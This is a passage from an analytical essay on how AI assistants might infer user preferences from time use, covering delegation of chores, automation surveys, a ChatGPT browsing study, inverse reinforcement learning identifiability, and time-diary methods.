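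Suppose two people each value a free hour at $20, and a certain dinner takes $6 of ingredients and an hour of work. Becker's full price for the dinner is $26 for both of them, so both should order it if a restaurant will deliver the same dinner for $24. But if the first person's direct value of cooking is plus $15, cooking the dinner costs that person 6 + 20 − 15 = $11. If the second person's is minus $8, it costs 6 + 20 + 8 = $34. The first cooks and the second orders, although they have the same kitchen, free time and taste in food.

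A designer who relied on Becker's price would see the first person turn down a $24 delivery for a $26 dinner and might conclude that this person thinks home-made food tastes better. The system would then recommend restaurants with home-style cooking, which the person would not want. The full price in the previous section was appealing partly because it separated circumstances from tastes, so that a system would not mistake a low wage for a love of films. Process benefits reduce that advantage. A preference model can still estimate v_i, but it needs evidence beyond the market price and the duration, such as whether the user says they like cooking.

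### Which chores to hand over

Margaret Reid proposed a test in 1934 to distinguish household production from consumption. As Jara-Díaz and Rosales-Salas report it, an activity is productive if someone could delegate it to a paid worker. Washing up passes the test, but playing the piano for pleasure and sleeping don't, even though sleep is a necessity. For activities that pass, DeSerpa's formula helps decide which ones a person should delegate.

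If an hour of help saves the user an hour and does the job equally well, the user should delegate whenever the value of saving the hour is greater than the cost of the help:

$$m - v_i > h$$

where h is the hourly price of the help. Suppose a free hour is worth $20 to the user and help costs $12 an hour. An hour of washing up has a direct value of minus $8, and an hour of necessary cooking has a direct value of plus $15.

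| Chore | Direct value of an hour | Value of saving an hour | Cost of help | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing up | −$8 | $28 | $12 | $16 |
| Necessary cooking | +$15 | $5 | $12 | −$7 |

Only the washing up is worth delegating. A model that counts time alone values an hour saved at $20 for either task, so it delegates both and predicts a gain of $8 from each. Underestimating the benefit of delegating the washing up, as the model does, is harmless, but delegating the cooking, which the user would rather keep, loses the user $7 an hour.

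Because the rule only compares two amounts, rough estimates are often enough. With these prices, the user should keep chores with a direct value above $8 an hour and delegate those below it. Washing up is so far below this threshold that its exact value hardly matters. If the user's free time becomes scarcer and an hour is worth $30, the threshold rises to $18 and the user should delegate cooking too, despite liking it as much as before. A system that stored "enjoys cooking, never delegate" would not make this change.

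The price of help matters just as much. If a robot could cook for $3 an hour, delegating the cooking would gain the user $2, and a time-only model would give the right advice on both chores. Cheap automation therefore makes it less important to know how people feel about their chores, as long as they don't prefer an hour of the chore to a free hour. The model could still give bad advice about activities people choose freely, because it counts $20 for every hour saved on them. It would recommend a five-minute summary to someone who was looking forward to reading the novel.

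The rule also assumes a correct estimate of the value of a free hour, and the availability of help affects that estimate. *A time allocation model considering external providers* (Rosales-Salas and Jara-Diaz, 2017) adds hired domestic help to a model descended from DeSerpa's. In results for Dutch households from Jara-Díaz's slides, a free hour is worth about €29 on average when the model includes outside help and about €39 when it doesn't, while the average wage is €15. The estimates vary enormously from person to person, but an agent using the higher figure would sometimes recommend paying for help when an agent using the lower one would advise against it.

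The value of free time also depends on how it is arranged. In *Measuring the Values for Time*, Palmquist, Phaneuf and Smith (2007) observe that an extra minute matters little to someone who wants to see a film, and that four separate hours allow different activities than one four-hour block. In their model, people clear a long block by moving chores to other times, and each further hour is harder to clear than the last. Their survey asked households about their typical week and whether they would buy regular hours of cleaning, lawn care or similar services at a given price. The results supported the model: the cost of an additional hour rose as the block got longer. So an hour of help on the Saturday when the user hopes to go hiking may be worth much more than the same hour spread over six weekday evenings, and a single value for m can't capture that difference.

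Help can have benefits and drawbacks besides getting the task done. *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* notes that some households employ a domestic worker partly for companionship.

The 2021 paper leaves open how to measure such benefits, and a dishwashing robot would not provide this one. Tastes may also change. Juster and colleagues allow that the satisfaction people get from activities may adapt to their constraints, so someone who delegates cooking at 22 may never find out whether they would have come to like it by having to cook every night.

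### What people want robots to do

If people follow something like the delegation rule, they should be more eager to hand over chores they dislike than chores they enjoy. The best data on this come from robotics. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the public which household tasks to include in a set of simulations for testing robots. They collected 540 activities from American, European and multinational time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days, and added more from the titles of how-to articles on WikiHow. After they removed duplicates and activities that their simulator couldn't handle, 2,090 remained.

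Respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each rated how much they wanted a robot to do 50 activities for them, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each activity received 50 ratings. Scrubbing the bathroom floor and similar jobs received the highest ratings, and playing games received the lowest. In a pilot, Li and colleagues replaced "robot" with "assistant" or "automation" and found no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the answers reflect more than people's feelings about robots.

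The ratings show which tasks people want to hand over, but not why. In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for reasons by grouping the rated tasks into about 50 broader activities and matching these with data from the American Time Use Survey. The survey provided the average time people spend on each activity, and an additional set of its questions covered how happy, stressed, tired or in pain people felt during it. Ray and colleagues then ranked the activities on each measure and calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

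| Measure | Rank correlation with desire for automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Happiness | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| Pain | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Stress | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| Sadness | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Tiredness | 0.07 | 0.62 |

People want an activity automated less when they are happier doing it and more when it involves more pain, but their desire for automation is almost unrelated to how much time they spend on it. The clearest example is kitchen work. Of the 20 household activities, preparing food and drink takes the most time, yet people want it automated the least. It ranks fairly high for happiness, while cleaning up afterwards ranks 18th, and people are keen to have a robot do the cleaning up.

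Ray and colleagues' findings don't show that people are indifferent to saving time. In DeSerpa's formula, the value of an hour as a resource is the same for all of a person's chores, so how the person ranks chores by the value of saving one hour depends entirely on how they feel about each. The survey question didn't specify whether to imagine one hour or occasion of each task, or the total benefit over a year. If respondents imagined one hour or occasion, the formula predicts roughly what Ray and colleagues found. If they imagined a year, it predicts that time should matter a lot, because getting rid of a daily chore saves many more hours than getting rid of an annual one.

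Ray and colleagues averaged time over everyone, including people who never do the activity, so their ranking reflects how common an activity is as well as how long it takes. Golf, for example, takes up 0.02 hours of the average person's day but about three hours of a golfer's. People also avoid the chores they hate. Men gave laundry and sewing a much higher priority for automation than women did, and they spend much less time on both. Women likewise gave repairs and lawn care a higher priority than men did, and they spend less time on those. If dislike makes people both want help with a chore and do less of it, hours spent will be a poor guide to who wants help.

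Even the link with happiness is modest. A correlation of −0.36 means that one ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from leisure activities on the list, such as sports, which make people happy but which hardly anyone would want a robot to do for them. An agent choosing among chores needs to know whether the link holds within household activities, where Ray and colleagues describe only a slight negative relationship. The result for pain is weaker still. With seven measures, there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, if the tests are independent.

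The three sets of numbers also come from different people in different years, so the study compares the average feeling about an activity with the average wish to automate it. It can't show whether the people who dislike ironing are the ones who want a robot to iron. The feelings come only from people who did the activity, which probably makes cooking look more enjoyable than people who avoid it would find it. Stress was the best predictor of the wish to automate for women and low happiness was the best for men, but differences between groups are suggestive at best. Only about 2% of the people who rated the tasks had high incomes, too few to say much about the users most likely to buy a household robot.

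### What people would pay a digital assistant to do

OpenAI asked for dollar amounts when it built its LifeVal evaluation. A rating from 1 to 10 doesn't require respondents to give anything up, and it doesn't translate into a price. In *LifeVal*, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) began with activities from time-use surveys and considered weighting each by the hours people spend on it, but rejected this for two reasons. Some tasks, such as preparing a tax return or choosing health insurance, take little time but have large consequences. Others, such as sleep, take a lot of time that a digital assistant can't save, even if it can give advice about them.

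The survey asked people to imagine a digital assistant that knows their preferences, makes no mistakes, and can give advice and carry out digital tasks. For each of up to 30 activities, respondents stated the most they would have paid for its help in 2025. Yang and colleagues capped the answers for each activity at the 95th percentile, averaged them, and used the averages to decide how many test tasks to collect in each of 148 categories. Household activities and services came to $1,812 per person a year, caring for and helping others to $1,289, and eating and drinking to $13. The total across the United States was about $1.7 trillion.

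The total is much less reliable than the ranking. The answers add up to roughly $6,400 per person a year across all the categories, whereas a Dots subscription costs $240. Respondents valued each activity separately and never had to say whether they could afford them all. They were also pricing a perfect assistant, which nobody has used. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, Yang and colleagues kept only the 1,826 who answered all five screening questions correctly. That probably removed many careless answers, but the remaining respondents may differ from the public in how well they understand AI products and how much they want them.

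Yang and colleagues checked the ranking against household spending, the wages of people who do similar work, and the feelings people report during each activity. The link was only moderate, with an R-squared of about 0.4, meaning that the comparison measures accounted for about 40% of the variation. They add that good or bad feelings during an activity "do not consistently translate into willingness to pay", which seems to contradict *Why Automate This?*

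Much of the difference probably arises because a robot that scrubs the bathroom floor saves time and unpleasantness but leaves roughly the same clean floor, while a digital assistant can also produce a better result. Suppose choosing health insurance takes an hour a year, and the user from the delegation example dislikes it as much as washing up. Saving that hour is worth $28. If the assistant also finds an equally good plan that is $600 cheaper, its help is worth $628. For decisions like this, comparing prices captures most of the benefit, and treating the choice as a time-consuming activity adds little.

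An assistant can also improve an hour without saving any of it. Respondents said they would pay $282 a year for help with socializing, relaxing and leisure, a category that includes hobbies and writing for pleasure. If people have chosen those hours freely, DeSerpa's reasoning implies that saving them is worth nothing, so most of the $282 is presumably for improving them, for example through advice on a difficult piano piece. The delegation rule leaves out this benefit, and an agent that only looked for hours to remove would never offer it.

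Neither survey shows how a particular user feels about cooking, and current models struggle to infer this from the information they already have. In LifeVal's tests, some grading criteria depended on information that, according to the task writers, appeared only in the user's earlier conversations. The model met about a third of these, compared with 56% of the criteria whose information came with the task. An assistant may therefore offer to order dinner for someone who told it three months earlier that cooking is the best part of their day.

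## Whether a goods model can say the same thing

An assistant that learns how much its user enjoys cooking can record this as a direct value of plus $15 on an hour of cooking, or as a preference for raw ingredients over delivered meals. Either record leads it to buy the ingredients. An economist could fairly object that these are two notations for the same theory, and that a designer who worries about which to use is wasting time.

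There is a proof behind this objection. Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter, whose theorem on joint production undermined Becker's full price, also showed how to turn any ranking of activities into a ranking of goods. Take a bundle of goods x and list every combination of activities that a person could carry out with it in T hours. The value of the bundle is the value of the best combination on the list:

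$$V(x) = \max_{Z} \; U(Z) \quad \text{such that } Z \text{ is feasible with goods } x \text{ and } T \text{ hours}$$

U is the person's ranking of activities, as before, and V is the ranking of goods that it implies. In the earlier example, the person has six free hours. Playing the piano starts at 10 units of pleasure an hour and falls by 2 each hour, while reading starts at 7 and falls by 1. With only a piano, the best plan is to play for five hours, until the pleasure runs out, for a total of 25 units. With only novels, it is to read for all six hours, for 24. With both, it is to spend three hours on each, for 37.5. So the person ranks owning both first, then the piano, then the novels. A shop that knew only these three totals could predict the person's purchases as well as a shop that also knew how the pleasure of each activity declines.

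This scheme covers even a beach house that its owner never has time to visit. The house adds no activity to the best plan, so it adds nothing to V.

### Counting hours among the goods

Economists can fit time into a goods model more simply by listing leisure as one more good. Its price is the hourly wage, so someone who turns down overtime is buying leisure. This answers the complaint that goods models leave out time, but a single leisure good treats an hour at the piano and an hour of television as the same purchase. A modeller can split leisure into hours of playing, hours of watching and so on. The model then has DeSerpa's utility function, and calling the hours "goods" doesn't change its predictions.

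The mathematics of AI makes the distinction look even thinner. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, many systems that learn from human behaviour score a whole course of events by adding up rewards:

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here ξ is the course of events, s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the person does, and R is the reward for doing a_t in s_t. If each step lasts an hour and T is 168, the formula ranks ways to spend a week. The piano is part of the situation, and playing it is an action.

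Such a model can represent activities, but its designer still has to include the right information in the description of the situation. For example, the pleasure of playing can fade only if s_t records how long the person has already been playing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that without careful design, rewards of this kind can't easily express preferences that stretch over time, such as wanting to keep a promise. A utility function over entire histories can express them, but it also allows empty explanations like the one for the apples and oranges.

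### A tool that halves the paperwork

All these translations hold for one state of technology, meaning whatever determines which activities a given set of goods and hours allows. Suppose the pianist gets a neighbour who objects to music after eight, so the pianist can play in only three of the six free hours. The piano by itself is now worth 21 units, and the novels are still worth 24. The ranking of the two has reversed, although the pianist likes playing as much as before. A model that contains only the ranking of goods has to represent this as a change of taste.

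AI agents change technology in this sense all the time. Suppose a user has 10 hours a week for forms and leisure, and the forms take 5. If an agent halves the time the forms take and the user has the same forms to file, leisure rises from 5 hours to 7.5.

A common way to infer tastes from hours is to assume that people maximize

$$U = \alpha \ln L + (1-\alpha)\ln F$$

where L is hours of leisure, F is hours of forms, and α is the strength of the taste for leisure. Someone with this utility function spends a share α of their time on leisure, so a designer can read the taste directly off the time share. Before the agent arrives, α is 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.75, and the designer concludes that the user has come to love leisure half as much again.

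The mistake shows up when circumstances change again. If the user cancels the agent, the model with α at 0.75 predicts 7.5 hours of leisure, but the forms take 5 hours again and leisure falls back to 5. If the user keeps the agent and gains 4 more free hours, the model predicts that one of them will go to paperwork, but all 4 will go to leisure because there are no more forms to fill in.

A defender of the goods model could count the agent as one of the goods in the bundle. People who own the agent would then have one ranking of everything else, and people who don't would have another. This works once people have made choices with the agent available, but every new tool creates combinations that nobody has chosen yet, and we can't rank those from past choices among goods. An activity model needs one new number, the time the forms now take, which the agent that fills them in can report.

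### When faster work frees time

Filling in forms is an extreme case because nobody wants more of them. How far hours move in general depends on how soon people have had enough of what an activity produces. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, use a utility function that separates the two possibilities. It adds up one term for each activity a:

$$v = \sum_a \frac{(\theta_a\, \xi_a\, h_a)^{\,1-1/\eta_a}}{1-1/\eta_a}$$

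Here h_a is the hours spent on the activity, θ_a is the taste for it, and ξ_a is efficiency, or how much an hour of it gets done. The last parameter, η_a, is low if the person soon has enough and high if more is nearly always welcome. If another free hour is worth ω in utility, Gossen's rule for dividing time gives

$$\ln h_a = (\eta_a - 1)(\ln \theta_a + \ln \xi_a) - \eta_a \ln \omega$$

Higher efficiency reduces the time spent on an activity if η is below 1, as with forms, and increases it if η is above 1. For example, software that makes home videos twice as quick to edit may lead a keen film-maker to spend more evenings editing.

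The table shows what happens to the user with 10 hours when the agent doubles the speed of the forms, for different values of η. The user's tastes are the same in every row, and η for leisure is 1.

| η for forms | Hours on forms | Hours of leisure | Forms completed, as a multiple of before | Taste for leisure read off the time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
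| 0.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.43 |

The third row uses logarithmic utility. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so ln(θξh) equals ln θ + ln ξ + ln h, and a rise in efficiency adds the same constant to utility however the person spends their time. It makes them better off but gives them no reason to reallocate their hours. If the agent doubles the user's efficiency at filling in forms, the user spends the same time on forms and completes twice as many.

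Logarithmic utility is popular because it makes tastes easy to infer from time shares, and XChoice, a framework for studying how people divide their day, uses it. But under logarithmic utility, an activity's efficiency can't affect the hours people spend on it. If those hours change after a new tool arrives, the designer can account for the change only by adjusting the taste weight α.

### ChatGPT and the home computer

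Blank and colleagues had data on an actual change of this kind, in the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Comscore collected the records by giving people free software and similar rewards for letting it track their browsing. A language model sorted the 160,000 most visited sites into productive ones, such as search, shopping and education, leisure ones, such as social media and games, and mixed ones.

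Comparing households that used ChatGPT with households that didn't would be misleading, because people often take it up when something in their lives changes. Someone who just lost a job may use it for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts who takes up ChatGPT but should be otherwise unrelated to later changes in browsing. Their instrument was the share of a household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. They compared browsing in 2024 with browsing in 2022, among households of similar age and income in the same area.

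The estimates are in log points, where an increase of 100 means multiplying by about 2.7. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the reported t-statistics.

| Browsing on home computers | Effect of adopting ChatGPT, in log points | As a multiple | 95% range of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 124 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure sites | 151 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 19 |
| Productive sites | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |

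Leisure browsing rose sharply, and its share of all browsing rose by 31 percentage points. Blank and colleagues describe productive time as unchanged, but the range of their estimate is so wide that productive time could have more than halved or more than doubled. As in the forms example, their explanation is that ChatGPT speeds up productive tasks and people spend the time they save on leisure. The browsing data supports the first part of this explanation. In half-hour windows that include ChatGPT, 80% of browsing time goes to productive sites and 8% to leisure sites.

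The second half is harder to reconcile with the table. In the forms example, the extra leisure replaces hours spent on forms. Here total browsing more than tripled, so most of the extra leisure must have replaced something other than productive browsing on the same computer, perhaps time on phones, television or sleep. The data cover only home computers, not phones or offline life, and Blank and colleagues warn against extrapolating to everything people do at home.

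The missing phone data may also inflate the estimates. Households one standard deviation higher on the instrument were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT on a home computer, and their leisure browsing rose by about 4% more. The method attributes the whole 4% to those few extra adopters, which produces the multiple of 4.5. If these households also took up ChatGPT on their phones, the method divides the effect among too few adopters.

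### From hours to efficiency

Blank and colleagues could see how long people spent on productive sites but not how much they got done, so they had to infer the gain in efficiency. They first used rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how households spend extra time online. When total browsing rises by 10%, leisure browsing rises by about 13.7% and productive browsing by about 9.3%. By that pattern, a rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should come with a rise of 102 in productive browsing, but the actual rise was 1. Blank and colleagues attribute the missing 101 log points to faster work, which gives an efficiency gain of 176%. If ChatGPT also made leisure sites more efficient, by half as much as productive ones, the estimated gain falls to 76%.

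Those percentages understate the speed-up the model implies. They are what Blank and colleagues call scaled gains, the speed-up raised to the power 1 − η, where η is the value for productive tasks. Under their preferred assumptions η is about 0.84, and undoing the exponent implies that the tasks became between about 32 and 520 times as fast. Every combination of assumptions in their table of results gives at least 23 times. ChatGPT may well replace half an hour on plumbing forums with a two-minute answer, as in one of their examples, but it can't have sped up all shopping, searching and coursework that much on average. The study is reasonable evidence that adopters shifted towards leisure. Its efficiency figures depend too much on the model to be used, and they aren't comparable with the gains of 25% to 56% that other researchers have measured at work.

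The calculation also has to assume that nobody's tastes changed, because taste and efficiency appear in the equation for hours only as the sum ln θ + ln ξ. If the user in the second row of the forms table cuts the hours on forms from 5 to 3.9, efficiency may have doubled, or the user may have come to value each completed form twice as much and so have had enough sooner. Both explanations predict the same hours in every circumstance, so a designer can't tell them apart from time diaries, however many years they cover.

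Counting the completed forms would show whether efficiency or taste changed. If efficiency doubled, the user completes 1.6 times as many forms as before; if taste changed, only 0.8 times as many. A personal agent that handles the forms has this count, but a recommender that sees only time on screen does not. If a recommender treated the additional 31 percentage points of leisure as a new taste, it would fill these households' feeds with entertainment and could not detect the mistake.

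### What behaviour leaves open

AI researchers encountered a more general version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest case. If every action in every situation has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so a model in which the person has no preferences is consistent with anything they do.

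Assuming that people choose better options more often, as the Bradley–Terry formula does, rules out the empty description but leaves many others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given pattern of behaviour:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

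Here f is the reward for action a in situation s, π is the probability that the person takes that action, and 𝒯 is the probability that situation s′ follows. The number λ measures how random the person's choices are, and γ measures how much weight they give to the next step. The function v can assign any number to each situation, and the resulting reward will still reproduce the person's behaviour perfectly. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find, but behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says this holds "regardless of how rich the data is", so more observations don't help.

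For example, suppose someone regularly walks to the church hall and plays the piano there. Two sets of rewards explain this behavior equally well.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the hall | −2 | 10 |
| Playing | 12 | 0 |
| Sitting in the hall without playing | 0 | −12 |
| *Total for walking there and playing* | 10 | 10 |
| *Total for walking there and sitting* | −2 | −2 |
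| *Total for playing at home, if there were a piano* | 12 | 0 |

In the first set, the person loves playing and puts up with the walk. In the second, the person loves the walk and plays only because sitting idle in the hall would be unpleasant. Both sets give the same total to each option the person currently has, counting an evening at home as 0. Their predictions differ once the person has a piano at home. The first predicts that the person will play there, and the second that they will keep walking to the hall. An agent that had learned the second set would advise against buying the piano.

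Setting v to zero everywhere gives a trivial solution, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this solution always fits perfectly but can still mispredict what people do when the consequences of their actions change. The implied ranking of goods has the same weakness because it summarizes what people choose under present technology. It therefore fits well, but a new tool can make it wrong.

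Many predictions are the same despite the ambiguity. If the church hall starts charging a fee that lowers the person's reward by 3 units, the evening is worth 7 under both sets, so both predict that the person will still go. Rawat and Rust report that several important kinds of prediction are robust in this way. They also describe how Google inferred route preferences from 110 million Maps trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16% to 24%. Roads change little from week to week, so it matters little whether the model has found the drivers' real reasons. Consumer theory developed through the study of price changes, where the rewards of individual activities often don't matter, so these results pose little problem for a goods model as long as only prices change.

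To learn more, an observer has to see the person in different circumstances. Cao and colleagues proved that a person's behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. In the example, putting a piano in the person's home and watching for a month would probably be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions for doing this with two different people, but they must have the same rewards. That is a strong assumption for a nurse and a banker whose free time differs in both amount and price.

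*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learning system choose the environments. Its method picks the conditions that would reveal most about what is still uncertain, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested. A personal agent can't rearrange someone's life as an experiment the way a robotics lab can change the weight of an object, although it could suggest a week of delivered dinners. The method also builds the reward from a list of features fixed in advance. If the list contains "owns a piano" but not "plays the piano", no choice of environments will recover the pleasure of playing.

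These results are a bigger problem for activity models than for goods models, because activity models have to infer more. A goods model only needs to rank bundles, and choices under stable conditions reveal a good deal about that ranking. An activity model is supposed to separate how much people like an activity from how long it takes and what it leads to, and behaviour in a single environment can't establish that separation. A designer who fits an activity model to one year of calendar data may get the second column of the table, with no warning that anything is wrong. Preferring simpler explanations wouldn't help much either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity can't even rule out that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want.

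But the activity model can use evidence that a goods model would misread. When a piano arrives or an agent takes over the forms, the change in behaviour helps distinguish between an activity model's candidate explanations, while a ranking of goods can only record that the person now wants different things. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer preferences from people's routes and daily activities, makes the general point that "formal equivalence does not imply inferential equivalence." Pollak and Wachter's construction turns a known ranking of activities into a ranking of goods. It cannot recover the ranking of activities from the ranking of goods, and a system that watches people shop starts from the goods.

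## What purchases, clicks and time diaries reveal

A shopping record contains an item, a price and a date, but not how long the customer spends using the item or how much time it saves. Economists have compared purchases of food and gym memberships with what people did afterwards. In both cases, a system trained only on the purchases would probably have misread what people wanted.

### A smaller grocery bill

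Americans spend much less on food once they retire, but they eat no less and no worse than others. Aguiar and Hurst (2005) showed this in *Consumption versus Expenditure*, using diaries in which a large cross-section of American households listed what they ate. Retired people also spent far more time shopping and cooking, so their lower food spending does not by itself show that many of them saved too little.

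Becker's full price, which is the money price plus the value of the time used, shows how spending can fall while consumption doesn't. Suppose a ready-made dinner costs $18 and takes ten minutes, and the same dinner made at home costs $7 and takes fifty. For a worker who values an hour at $20, the full prices are $21.33 and $23.67, so the worker buys the ready-made one. If retirement lowers the value of an hour to $10, the full prices become $19.67 and $15.33, so the person starts cooking and spends 61% less on the same dinner.

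A system trained on spending would have only the 61% as evidence. It could forecast next week's grocery bill accurately, yet it might also infer that the person had lost interest in good food or run short of money, and recommend cheaper meals to someone who would rather have a sharper kitchen knife.

Knowing that someone has stopped work isn't enough to correct the mistake. Aguiar and Hurst found that unemployed households also spend less on food, but they eat less or worse food too, a decline roughly in line with the effect of job loss on long-run income. A retired cook and a laid-off worker can have the same amount of free time and the same drop in grocery spending, so a system needs data on what they eat to tell them apart.

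More recent work makes it doubtful that retirement leaves diets unchanged. Stephens and Toohey (2025), in *Changes in Nutrient Intake at Retirement*, used surveys spanning 40 years and data that follow the same people over time, and found that calories and nutrients fall at retirement. People who no longer commute or lift things may need fewer calories. But Stephens and Toohey also found a drop in an index that relates the make-up of a person's diet to long-run income, which is harder to explain by a smaller appetite. Their results concern what people eat, so they don't contradict the increase in cooking. Hurst (2008), in *The Retirement of a Consumption Puzzle*, reports that the average household cuts spending only on food and work-related expenses when it retires, while nearly all its other everyday spending stays level or rises. A household that was simply short of money would probably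 cut back more widely.

### Gym members who stay at home

In the retirement case, spending falls by more than the activity it pays for. Gym memberships show the opposite error, in which people pay for an activity and then don't do it. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. Staff swiped each member's card during the workout, so the attendance records are unusually accurate.

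At two of the clubs, a member could pay $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. DellaVigna and Malmendier looked at the first six months of 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70. They paid an average of $75.26 a month and came 4.36 times, or $17.27 a visit. 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit for the same number of visits. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 spent.

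The monthly fee only pays off at about eight visits, so a designer who assumes that people know what they are buying would infer from the contract that these gym members go at least twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier give this inference as an example of the bias that comes from studying contracts without attendance data. Members also overestimated their attendance when asked, predicting 9.5 visits a month when the actual figure was 4.17. After their last visit, they took an average of 2.3 full months to cancel, which would cost someone paying $80 a month about $185.

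Members may choose the monthly contract for other reasons. Some people dislike paying at every visit, and salespeople may push the contract. A member may also deliberately buy unlimited visits to remove one excuse for staying at home, and could reasonably pay more per visit for that. But this strategy doesn't explain why members forecast twice as many visits as they made. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the more likely explanation. Members may overestimate either their future self-control or how easily a workout will fit into the day.

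The membership contract mostly shows what members hoped to do, while the card swipes show what they did. An activity model trained on the swipes would predict attendance better than a goods model trained on the contracts. But it might not describe what is good for members any better, because someone who went once in March may wish they had gone eight times. An agent that cancelled the membership because of low attendance would save the member money but might also end their attempt to exercise.

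Clicks, like card purchases, record what people do rather than what they hope to do, and they are timestamped. But a website's log covers only the time a user spends on that site. In 2025, Americans spent an average of 37 minutes a day playing games or using a computer for leisure, including social media. Even a company that recorded all of those minutes would have data on only about 2.6% of the day, and none on what users gave up to spend their time that way.

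### How interviewers record a day

Time diaries cover all 24 hours of the day. According to the time-use researcher Gershuny, radio broadcasters collected national diaries from the 1930s, starting with the BBC in 1938, and commercial television channels followed, presumably to sell advertising.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with about 6,100 people aged 15 and over. Each person describes only the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The interviewer goes through the activities in order, asking how long each lasted and, usually, where it took place and who else was there. If someone was doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one. Coders then give each main activity a six-digit code that places it in one of 17 broad categories.

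The codes depend on rules that users of the data could easily get wrong. Making breakfast for a son counts as a household activity, not childcare. Watching television with a child counts as leisure. Travel and waiting are coded by their purpose, so driving to a stadium and queuing outside it both count as leisure. A model trained on these categories may therefore treat time stuck in traffic as leisure.

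| Activity, 2025 | Hours per day, everyone | Share doing it on a given day | Hours per day, those who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and related activities | 3.32 | 41.5% | 7.98 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.16 | 95.1% | 5.43 |
| Watching television (part of leisure) | 2.61 | 74.3% | 3.51 |
| Housework, such as cleaning and laundry | 0.56 | 36.1% | 1.55 |
| Preparing food and cleaning up | 0.71 | 65.2% | 1.09 |
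| Lawn and garden care | 0.19 | 10.0% | 1.90 |

The first column is the product of the other two, so hardly anyone's day matches the averages. The 3.32 hours of work, for example, is an average of people who work about eight hours and people who don't work at all. Some averages changed a lot between 2015 and 2025. Leisure time on games and computers rose from 25 minutes a day to 37, while socializing fell from 41 minutes to 35.

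The survey also shows roughly where the hours go when people stop working. People aged 65 to 74 work 2.7 hours a day less than people aged 55 to 64. They have 1.7 more hours of leisure and spend about 34 more minutes on household activities and 8 more minutes on shopping and services. The survey doesn't follow the same people as they age, but the pattern fits Aguiar and Hurst's account.

Other countries run similar surveys with different codes. The Multinational Time Use Study (2020), which Gershuny began in the mid-1980s, puts more than 100 of these surveys into one format with 69 activity codes. It covers about 30 countries and 1.5 million diary days. Its most detailed files start a new row whenever the main activity, second activity, location, device use or who is present changes. Its compilers fill some of the gaps. For example, if a diary is blank at the start of the day and the first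 entry is a shower, they assume the person was asleep until then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never fills in a missing activity. A developer who pooled the two sources would be training partly on the compilers' assumptions about how people behave.

### What a diary leaves out

The American survey records only the main activity, except that it also asks whether a child under 13 was in the person's care while they did something else. Adults living with a child under 13 average 5.1 hours a day of this kind of care, while adults living with a child under 6 spend 2.3 hours on childcare as a main activity. The two groups overlap but aren't identical, yet most childcare clearly happens during other activities. Without the extra question, a model would represent a parent as spending two hours cooking and watching television, with no sign that the parent can't leave the house.

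Radio during cooking and messages during a film are not recorded at all. Neither survey measures attention. Two hours recorded as television might have been spent watching a film, or ironing in front of the set and listing the ironing second. The Multinational Time Use Study's fields for a second activity and for device use hint at divided attention, but they don't show how much focus was left for the main activity.

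A one-day diary is also unlikely to capture a rare activity. Suppose everyone chooses health insurance on one day a year. About 17 diaries in a sample of 6,100 would include it, and the chance for any particular person is less than 0.3%. In 2025, a government shutdown also stopped all interviews for six weeks, so no diaries exist for September 30 to November 11. The bureau gives later diaries more weight to compensate, but this cannot recover activities that people do only in October.

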